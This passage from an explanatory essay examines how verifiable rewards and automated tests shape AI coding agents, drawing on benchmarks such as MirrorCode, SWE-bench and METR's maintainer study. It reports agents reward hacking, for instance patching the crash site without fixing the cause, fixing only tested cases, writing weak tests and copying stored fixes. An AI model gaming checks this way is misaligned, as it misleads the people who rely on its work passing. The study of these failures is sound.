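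Developers already train models on a variety of tasks. The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained separate copies of its largest model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, with a verifier scoring the outcome in each case, then merged the copies into one model (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). The final stage of training took 13.3 days, of which 4.7 went to reinforcement learning and the rest to training on demonstrations.

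### New abilities or better odds

A higher score after RLVR could mean that the model has learned to do something new. It could also mean that it now does reliably what it previously did by luck. Yue and colleagues tried to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

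pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A base model might solve each of two problems 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is then 2%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises to 30% and pass@256 falls from about 99% to 50%. The model is now far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

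Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared base models, or the starting models for code and visual problems, with RLVR-trained versions. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

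A base model might guess a numerical answer correctly given enough tries, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in one set of school mathematics questions. It also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers tested this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes existing reasoning more likely without adding new reasoning. By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 raised its results at every number of tries (k).

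The equation from Rad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. At p = 0 the rate of learning is zero, because a solution that never appears among the attempts cannot receive a reward. But the equation treats each problem separately. In a real network, what a model learns on one problem can change its chances on another, so practice on problems it can sometimes solve might help it solve one it never could before.

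In reply, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, in which developers choose the order of the problems. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result.

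Cheng and colleagues found that RLVR often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but not always. On most mathematics benchmarks, their trained models had higher pass@1 but lower pass@1024 than the base models. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised one model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On another benchmark, adding programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change.

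They also classified the strategies a model used on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each question before training and 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to prove that the base model would never use those strategies. Their theory shows that training could widen coverage by making rare strategies more common, without creating new ones, so the BoxNet results do not settle the dispute either.

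The dispute matters less to premise 1 than its participants might suggest. A company that asks an agent to fix its billing program benefits if the odds of a fix on the first attempt rise from 2% to 60%, wherever the skill came from. The dispute matters more to how long the advantage lasts, because if RLVR can only make a model do more reliably what its base model already does occasionally, gains in checkable fields will stop unless base models improve as well.

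### Gains that did not come from the checker

A rise in scores after training doesn't prove that the checker's judgments caused it. In *Spurious Rewards*, R. Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards that were unrelated to correctness or favoured wrong answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that models such as Qwen2.5-Math still became substantially more accurate. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes some of these rewards. A random reward passes half of all attempts regardless of quality, so t − f (the pass rate for right answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones) is zero. An inverted reward passes wrong answers and fails right ones, so t − f is −1 and training should make the model worse.

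Other papers offer rival explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the effect to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* likewise argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead examines the limit that developers place on each update, and argues that with random rewards the limited updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are. Its experiments used training data that the researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, so memorised training problems are a less likely cause of their results.

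Whichever explanation is right, comparing a model before and after RLVR gives only weak evidence for premise 1, especially if the comparison uses Qwen2.5-Math and well-known mathematics problems. The SWE-Gym study avoids this weakness by comparing models that received the same kind of training with different tests. The experiments that deliberately add errors are also more informative, because they change only the checker and measure the effect on accuracy.

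None of these designs compares a field that has automatic checkers with one that lacks them. The closest evidence is on how training a model on checkable problems affects its other abilities. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and programming, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not consistently improve its other abilities. If that pattern holds for larger models, skills learned in fields with a checker will not reliably carry over to fields without one.

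## How a checker helps an agent while it works

A checker can also help a model without any further training. An agent fixing the billing bug can run the tests, see which ones fail, change the code and run them again, as often as its budget allows. If the company has no tests, the agent can write some, though they may miss the same things its code does.

*SpecFirst* (2026) describes this loop for agents that must reproduce a program without seeing its source code. The agent runs the program on inputs of its choice and reads the documentation to learn how it behaves. It then writes, tests and refines its own version until it judges the work complete enough.

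### Catching errors before they add up

Suppose the company wants a whole new billing program. The job has 20 parts, and the agent gets each part right 80% of the time. If it tries each part only once, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

Now suppose that tests expose every mistake immediately, and the agent redoes a faulty part until it passes. Each part takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the whole job takes about 25 attempts instead of 20. Even with a limit of five attempts per part, the agent finishes the job correctly about 99% of the time, whereas without the tests it would almost certainly fail.

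Most tests miss some mistakes. If they catch a share d of the faulty attempts, and the agent moves on whenever the tests pass, the chance that a finished part is right is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − d)).

Raising this to the power of 20 gives the chance that the whole program is right.

| Share of faulty attempts the tests catch | Chance that all 20 parts are right |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 9% |
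| 80% | 38% |
| 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 95% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, which overstates the benefit of retrying if the agent has misunderstood how refunds work and repeats the same mistake every time. But a failed test often shows what went wrong, which makes the next attempt better, and in those cases the calculation understates the benefit.

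Small error rates add up in real products too. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), nine models built 17 web products through a series of feature requests. Another agent tested each product in a web browser only after it was finished, following 544 test plans in all. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every plan. Each product had 32 plans on average, so a 2% failure rate is enough to make many builds fail at least one. Later models are closing the gap quickly. Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53%.

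### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode is a benchmark built around this way of working. The research institute Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. They announced it in April 2026 and launched it in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In each task, an agent has to rebuild an existing program that takes typed commands and outputs text, without seeing the source code or using the internet. The 25 target programs range from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages.

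The agent can check its work very well. It can read the documentation, run the original program on any input and compare the output with that of its own version. Epoch AI explains that the agent also gets a set of example tests and a tool that scores its code against them. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the output must match the original's exactly. About a third of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't succeed by storing a table of the right answers. A task counts as solved only if the rebuilt program passes every test.

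Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks for the same job. The best rebuilt versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the strict rule. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

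The human times are uncertain. In an interview before the release, Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on the benchmark, told Epoch AI that such estimates were guesses and that he had no data on them. He also said agents can keep going for so long because an exact specification lets them tell how much of the program already works. Without one, an agent might easily lose track of its progress, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and the software around it has to condense the earlier work from time to time on a long job.

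According to the MirrorCode paper, as quoted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 466*, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that scored over 99%. Models struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library. The paper counts Pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code, among the successes, but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks. The two sources may define success differently, since Epoch AI also describes gotree as rebuilt despite its one failed test.

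Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at launch, 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Memory may explain some of this success, because the target programs are open source and the models have probably seen their code in training. However, agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation in a screening test and failed to rebuild others that showed signs of it, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the results.

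Other large projects have had a working program to compare with. By April 2026, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely on its own, in an experiment Nicholas Carlini ran at Anthropic. A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can carry out. Existing C programs can test a new compiler, because an established one such as GCC shows what each program should do. Adamczewski's impression was that Carlini stopped when progress seemed to stall and attempts to speed up the compiler's output were introducing bugs. But Adamczewski wasn't sure, and thought Carlini might simply have had a $20,000 budget.

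Porting a program means rewriting it in another language, as when Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was ported to Rust in July 2026. Anyone porting a program can work from its source code as well as its behaviour, so a successful port is weaker evidence than MirrorCode that agents can work out a program's structure for themselves.

### Greenblatt's three classes of task

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offered a general account of such projects in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). He argues that easy checking helps at two levels. Developers can train models on the task, and an agent can keep applying effort while it works, because the tests let it recover from bad decisions. He divides tasks into three classes:

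1. software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, including for the agent itself;
2. tasks that developers can readily check for training or evaluation, but that the agent cannot easily check while working;
3. tasks that are harder to check at all.

A competition mathematics problem can belong to the middle class, because the model's developers can score thousands of attempts with an answer key that the model doesn't have while it works. The Brazilian strategy belongs to the last class.

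Greenblatt's impression is that the gap between the first two classes is much larger than the gap between the last two. Developers can use RLVR in both of the first two classes, but only in the first can the agent also check itself. If he is right, AI's lead on checkable work may come more from checking at run time than from training. Premise 1 attributes the lead to training alone, so it would need widening. A company could then gain much of the advantage by writing good tests for its own work, even if no developer trained a model on them. But Greenblatt did not measure either gap, and the classes may differ in more than who can do the checking.

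His best-known figure is a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, he put the horizon at a 50% success rate somewhere between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026, assuming the agent may spend about as much as a person would cost. He estimates that this horizon is around 20 times as long as the one on METR's own set of tasks. He had expected a ratio of about 4, and he finds a ratio well above 100 plausible.

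These are one researcher's estimates, based on his own trials and a few demonstrations by others. Greenblatt attributes most of the factor of 20 to differences between the two sets of tasks, which include how well the work suits step-by-step improvement as well as how easy it is to check, so the factor doesn't measure the effect of checking alone. He also thinks the horizon is much shorter at a 90% success rate. For the end of 2026, he forecast a horizon of years to decades at 50%, but something more like hours or days at 90%.

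In his own trials, Greenblatt used software he had written to coordinate agents and gave them two programming projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result beat, or came close to beating, a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other seemed likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Both had low-quality code. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and he had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean up their code. He did not say what the projects were, so nobody else can repeat the trials.

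He found that the agents were much weaker at what he calls taste and judgment, meaning good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. This was the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small research projects. Agents made poor choices or rated something as good when it wasn't. He believes that taste is improving much more slowly than general skill at agentic work. He suggests this may be because taste comes mostly from a model's initial training on text, or from reinforcement learning in the same field. He thinks initial training progresses perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall, but he expected that it might advance unusually fast in 2026, in which case the obstacle could shrink quickly.

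A benchmark from the data company Snorkel provides some independent evidence of a gap in taste. In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports two solve rates for each model. The stricter rate also depends on a judge's score for taste and on design preferences listed in each task's rubric.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Solve rate including taste |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
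| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

The model with the highest basic rate has the lowest rate once taste counts, so a model that is better at writing working code is not always better at design. A single set of scores can't show whether taste is also improving more slowly. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the two rates rose by about the same proportion.

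### Checking the work or dividing it

One reply to Greenblatt's post suggested that agents also do so well on these projects because the work splits easily into small jobs. A programmer who knows little about the whole project could pick one failing test, run the original program to see the correct behaviour, write the missing piece and run the tests to check that nothing else has broken. After a few days, another programmer could take over. A large team working this way might finish a project that would take one person a year, without anyone working on a task for more than a few days.

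On this view, the agents' true horizon may also be only a few days or a week. The reply adds that such a team would write hard-to-maintain code and make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover. Agents seem to fail in roughly the same way. Greenblatt accepted much of this and said his own software mostly works by dividing up tasks. He pointed out that agents able to do a week's work at a time could still have large effects if enough valuable work can be divided this way.

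The two explanations are hard to separate because tests both reveal mistakes and let a newcomer change one part of a program without understanding the rest. A better comparison would use tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide. Designing a new way to compress files might be one, since a program can measure the compressed size and confirm that the original file comes back intact, but the parts of the method have to fit together. If agents could do months' worth of such work, easy checking would be the better explanation, but if they managed only a few days' worth, the ease of dividing the work would matter more. Researchers could also have people rebuild a MirrorCode program in short shifts and measure how much longer they took than a team that stayed throughout.

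The evidence is mixed. Greenblatt also gave his agents an AI research task that was easy to check, and they made only between a few days' and just over a week's progress. That fits the reply, but it also fits Greenblatt's view that tasks needing new ideas are harder. Another possible explanation is that people had already optimised well what the agents were trying to improve. MirrorCode seems to be evidence against the reply, since a complete rebuild requires a structure for the whole program, but that structure may not need to be very good. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from the documentation and the running original, and tended to put everything in a single file, unlike human programmers.

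If dividing the work matters most, a good checker for a new field will help agents with long projects only if those projects can be split into small parts.

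## What passing automated tests does and does not show

If the repaired billing program passes 200 tests, it behaves correctly on those 200 cases, provided the expected answers are right. A programmer can infer from this that it will also charge other customers correctly, but the strength of that inference depends on how well the tests match the orders real customers place.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to change how Django hands a password to a database program that accepts passwords only as text. The project's test tried only one password, "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five AI-written fixes passed, although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

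### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule turns a checker's error rates into the chance that a passing attempt is right. As before, p is the share of attempts that are right, t is the chance that a right attempt passes, and f is the chance that a wrong one passes. Then

P(right | pass) = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its attempts right, and the automated tests pass all of the right attempts and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones pass. Only about 69% of the passing attempts (100 of 145) are therefore right, even though the tests catch 95% of the wrong ones.

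The table gives the same calculation for other agents and other tests, still assuming that every right attempt passes.

| Share of attempts that are right | 1% of wrong attempts pass | 5% pass | 20% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| 80% | over 99% | 99% | 95% |

Work that passes the same test suite is much more likely to be correct when the agent is good at the task. A pass is least reliable on tasks the agent rarely gets right, which are the ones where a person most needs the check.

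False rejects matter less here. If only 70% of right attempts pass, the chance that a passing attempt in the first example is right falls from 69% to 61%. Their main effect is that a failure no longer shows that the work is bad.

### Trying until the tests pass

These figures assume that the agent submits its first attempt. Agents usually run the tests and try again, which can greatly reduce the share of passing work that is right. For example, an agent might always do 10 of 100 jobs correctly and never manage the other 90, with each wrong attempt having a 5% chance of passing. With one attempt per job, 10 right results pass and so do four or five wrong ones. If the agent may try ten times and submits the first attempt that passes, wrong results pass on 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of the 90 jobs it can't do, or about 36 jobs. Only 22% of the passing work is then right.

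Retrying does this damage because jobs differ in difficulty, and the hardest ones supply a growing share of the passes as the number of tries increases. If every attempt at every job had the same chance of success, right and wrong passes would build up at the same rate. The earlier calculation for a program with 20 parts was a favourable case of this kind.

An agent that can see the tests may also respond to a failure by fixing only the case in the test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) traces this problem to older repair programs, whose fixes often worked for little beyond the test suite. With today's agents, it is harder to tell which tests guided the repair and which check it independently. Keeping some tests hidden, as MirrorCode's developers did, partly preserves that independence.

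Training against the tests has a similar effect over a longer period, as the experiments with deliberately faulty checkers showed.

Reward hacking is scoring well on a checker without doing what its designers wanted to measure. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents it in agents that repair security flaws. Benchmarks for this work often supply one input that crashes a program, and count a repair as successful if that input no longer causes a crash. An agent can pass by adding a check where the program crashes, without fixing the mistake elsewhere in the code that caused the crash. After one such repair, the program no longer crashed on the test input but could silently work with the wrong data.

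On the 213 tasks in Shen and colleagues' benchmark, the three best agents passed the single-input test more than 97% of the time. When the researchers added other inputs that triggered the same flaw, the rate fell to between 75% and 82%. When they also checked that the program still handled ordinary inputs properly, it fell to roughly half. They had chosen flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so a superficial repair probably fails more often on this benchmark than in repair work generally. The definition of reward hacking doesn't require an intention to cheat, and an agent that mistakes the place of the crash for its cause gets the same undeserved pass as one that cheats deliberately.

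### Wrong fixes that pass

SWE-bench and its variants use the same kind of task as SWE-Gym, including the tests that came with the original fix. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 such tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers. The original programmers wrote their tests to confirm one particular change and had no reason to anticipate every other possible fix. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), SWE-bench also ignored useful existing tests in files that the original change had not modified, which made agents look considerably better than they were.

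Yu and colleagues looked for wrong fixes by strengthening the tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. Then a model altered the original fix to introduce subtle errors, kept the versions that still passed, and wrote further tests to catch them. Three models voted on whether each altered version was wrong.

The researchers applied the new tests to 11,041 passing fixes from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, and the tests rejected 2,184 (20%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. If the new verdicts are correct, a fix from that agent that passed the original tests had a 79% chance of being right, and at least 44% of its wrong fixes had passed those tests (16.6 points out of 37.8), far above the 5% in the earlier example. Strong agents tend to make plausible mistakes,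 which are the kind that ordinary tests miss.

Other estimates are lower. The extra tests in *Probe to Generate* (2026) reduced the success rates of ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. Some of the difference probably comes from how hard each group searched for errors, and some may come from mistakes in the new tests, since language models wrote many of them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that anyone comparing an agent's fix with the original fix still has to decide whether a difference in behaviour breaks a requirement or is acceptable.

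The problem persists with newer models and larger tasks. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on reimplementing 36 changes to software for training and running AI models, averaging more than 1,800 lines per change. Of the submissions that passed all the official tests, 32% failed additional hidden tests. In 24 of the 36 tasks, no official test checked a numerical result.

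Fifteen of the changes were meant to save time, memory or communication between machines, but for 13 of them no official test measured the saving. A program could leave out the improvement and still pass. One change was supposed to send only the numbers updated since the last step. Deng and colleagues built a faulty version that sent 65,536 numbers when only 655 had changed, and it passed the official tests.

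### Correct fixes that fail

Tests also commonly reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. It covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500.

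In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original code. For example, one set of tests called a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. In one of these tasks, the original change fixed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the agents mentioned only one.

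An agent can sometimes pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the later version of Django that introduced it. Strict tests can thus favour a model that has seen the answer over one that has worked out a good solution.

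OpenAI at first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. After AI agents investigated those tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and based on their verdicts, 249 were broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

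The engineers named overly weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the full set, which estimated that between 15% and 24% of the tasks were impossible to solve as stated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' stored histories.

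Repairing a test is difficult because reducing one kind of error, rejecting correct fixes or accepting wrong ones, can increase the other. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a language model loosened tests that appeared too strict, and 61% of the fixes that had failed only those tests then passed. But when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that had seemed fair, 29% of the fixes that had failed only those tests also passed, so some of the 61% may be wrong fixes that passed a weakened test.

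Tightening tests is difficult because a stricter test may reject correct fixes. Zhang and colleagues, who audited the SWE-Gym training tasks, kept a new test only if it accepted the original fix and every other passing fix that they had not shown to be wrong. They could not add tests to 81 tasks whose existing tests were known to accept wrong fixes, mostly because every passing fix except the original was wrong, which left no other correct fix to check a new test against.

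### What maintainers would accept

Even a perfect test of a program's behaviour leaves out things that matter to the people who maintain it. In open-source projects, programmers submit changes as pull requests, and a maintainer decides whether to merge each one into the main code. In March 2026, METR published a study comparing maintainers' decisions with the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests.

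METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models for 95 issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request, though they may sometimes have guessed. They could accept it or ask for revisions, and they gave their main reason for any rejection.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To account for the strictness and inconsistency of human review, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes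 that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had wrongly accepted them. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to detect. Later models may have the same weakness, since newer models' scores on the Snorkel benchmark described earlier were also much lower when taste was included.

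METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments. SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length for precise estimates, but the difference is large enough to matter for any forecast based only on tests.

The evidence on progress over time is weaker. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The data are therefore compatible with equally fast progress on both measures.

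METR warned against reading the results as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to a reviewer. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The study covered one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

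METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 issues, the tests rejected valid work on only one. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but that audit examined tasks that a model kept failing, where overly strict tests would be more common. METR's 27 issues were not a random sample either.

### Tests that agents write

In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files across 33,596 pull requests. A useful test normally contains an explicit check, called an assertion, that fails if the result differs from what it should be. They found that 80.2% of the changes had no explicit check or only a weak one, such as confirming that the program returned something. A billing test with only that check would pass whether the bill was $10 or $10,000.

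The figure overstates how many of the tests are useless. Banik and colleagues looked only at the lines an agent had added, so a small edit to a file full of good checks could count as weak. They also did not count implicit checks, such as a test that fails if the program crashes. New files are a fairer measure, because the agent wrote everything in them. Among new files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex produced 65% of all the pull requests, which lowers the overall figure. The data end in July 2025. However, a "strong" check only compares the result with a definite value, which could be wrong.

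It also matters when an agent writes its tests. A test for a bug should fail before the repair and pass afterwards, because otherwise it may not detect the bug. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 fixes in which agents had also edited tests. In 52% of them, the agent wrote all the surviving tests after finishing the necessary code changes. The logs recorded a test failing before the repair and passing afterwards in only 8.7%. Tests written after the repair can easily be based on what the new code does, including its mistakes.

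### Ten rebuilt Linux utilities

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin, is more favourable to AI-written code, though it also shows how misleading an agent's own tests can be. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 rebuilt ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals. They could not run the originals or read their code. The agents turned each manual into a list of features and a set of tests, wrote the program, and then audited it repeatedly in separate sessions. The researchers added public tests where they existed, and a person settled ambiguities in the manuals.

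The researchers compared the AI-written programs with the human-written ones using fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or randomly altered input and records whether it crashes or hangs. They had not let the agents use fuzz testing during development, so it was an independent check. It exposed 19 distinct failures in the human versions and 5 in the AI versions. The AI version had fewer failures for five of the ten programs and the same number for the other five.

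Part of that advantage came from better design. The AI version of make, a program that builds other software from its source code, limits how many times one definition can refer to another, which avoids a crash in the original. In other cases, the AI version avoided a crash by doing less. One human version crashed on a complicated nested command that the AI version rejects as an error. The AI version of tnftp, a file-transfer program, avoided a crash involving international characters because it discards any that a user types.

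Fuzz testing cannot detect a missing feature if the program keeps running. The AI version of less, a program for reading text files, accepted eleven options that had no effect. Four rounds of auditing missed these faults, as did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything.

The rebuilt make passed all the tests the agents had written for it and went through more than 20 rounds of auditing, but it could build little beyond a simple program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software with it, including several well-known databases. Fixing the problems took about another week. The tests and the program came from the same reading of the manual, so a feature the agents had misunderstood or overlooked could be missing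 from both.

MirrorCode's agents had a better source of answers because they could run the original program and compare outputs. That access may matter as much as the number of tests. The Wisconsin results also come from one experienced team that supervised the agents closely, and from well-known programs whose code the model may have seen in training. These results show that careful use of agents can produce sturdy programs, but not how often ordinary users would do the same.

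### Which qualities are cheap to check

Crashes and hangs are the easiest faults to look for, because nobody has to work out the correct output first. A computer can try random inputs for days with little supervision, although a person may have to examine the failures it reports. Correct output is also easy to check when there is an independent source of answers, such as an older version of the program. Speed and memory use are easy to measure, but somebody has to decide to measure them. In InfraDev, 13 of the 15 performance changes came with no tests that measured either.

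Checking that a program is complete takes more work. Someone has to turn each requirement into a test that would fail if the feature did nothing, or use the program for real work and see what is missing. A maintainer still has to judge whether the code is readable and suits the rest of the project. Training against ordinary tests therefore rewards some parts of good programming much more directly than others, so premise 1 applies unevenly even within software, the field people most often use to illustrate it.

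The manager with the billing bug could calculate last year's bills with both the old and new programs and look at every bill that differs. If the repair is good, the bills should differ only where duplicate charges were removed. That comparison would give her a better reason to rely on the new code than the original tests alone, though it wouldn't show whether the next programmer will be able to understand the code.

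## Whether checkable fields have advanced faster

Premise 1 is that models improve faster at work an automatic checker can score than at other work. Evidence from software alone can't establish this, because the comparison also requires measuring how fast models are improving at strategy, writing or medical advice over the same years.

### What a fair comparison needs

AI can be more capable in one field without having improved faster there. If a model completes 90% of programming tasks and 30% of strategy tasks, models may always have been better at programming, and the two skills may now be improving equally fast. Greenblatt's 20-fold ratio between time horizons, for instance, is a difference in capability at one date.

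Comparing the speed of progress across fields also requires a common unit. A rise from 40% to 60% on a mathematics test may be more or less progress than a rise from 10% to 20% on a writing test, because the questions differ in difficulty. Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person, but the result depends on which person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared how long outside contractors and regular maintainers took on several issues from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

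A fair comparison also needs two fields that differ in little besides checkability, but real fields differ in much more. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) estimates that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs, with median pay of around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives roughly $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. An AI developer would therefore have good reason to spend more on coding than on writing, even if a machine could grade essays perfectly.

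Fields also don't divide neatly into checkable and uncheckable. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, list a different kind of check for each of five fields. A program can compare mathematical expressions, match answers to science questions, run code, or test an engineering design with a solver, but checking an answer about health requires judging its meaning. They add that solvers can be so slow and fragile that even a structured field becomes hard to verify at scale.

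Epoch AI's scores for separate fields cannot show which field has advanced faster over the long term. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, and it has separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method scales every version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The separate versions can still show a sudden jump in one field, or that one company's models are unusually good at it.

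### Work that benchmarks leave out

Benchmark designers need tasks they can score repeatedly at a reasonable price. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, yet the benchmarks the paper examines barely cover the main skills of either.

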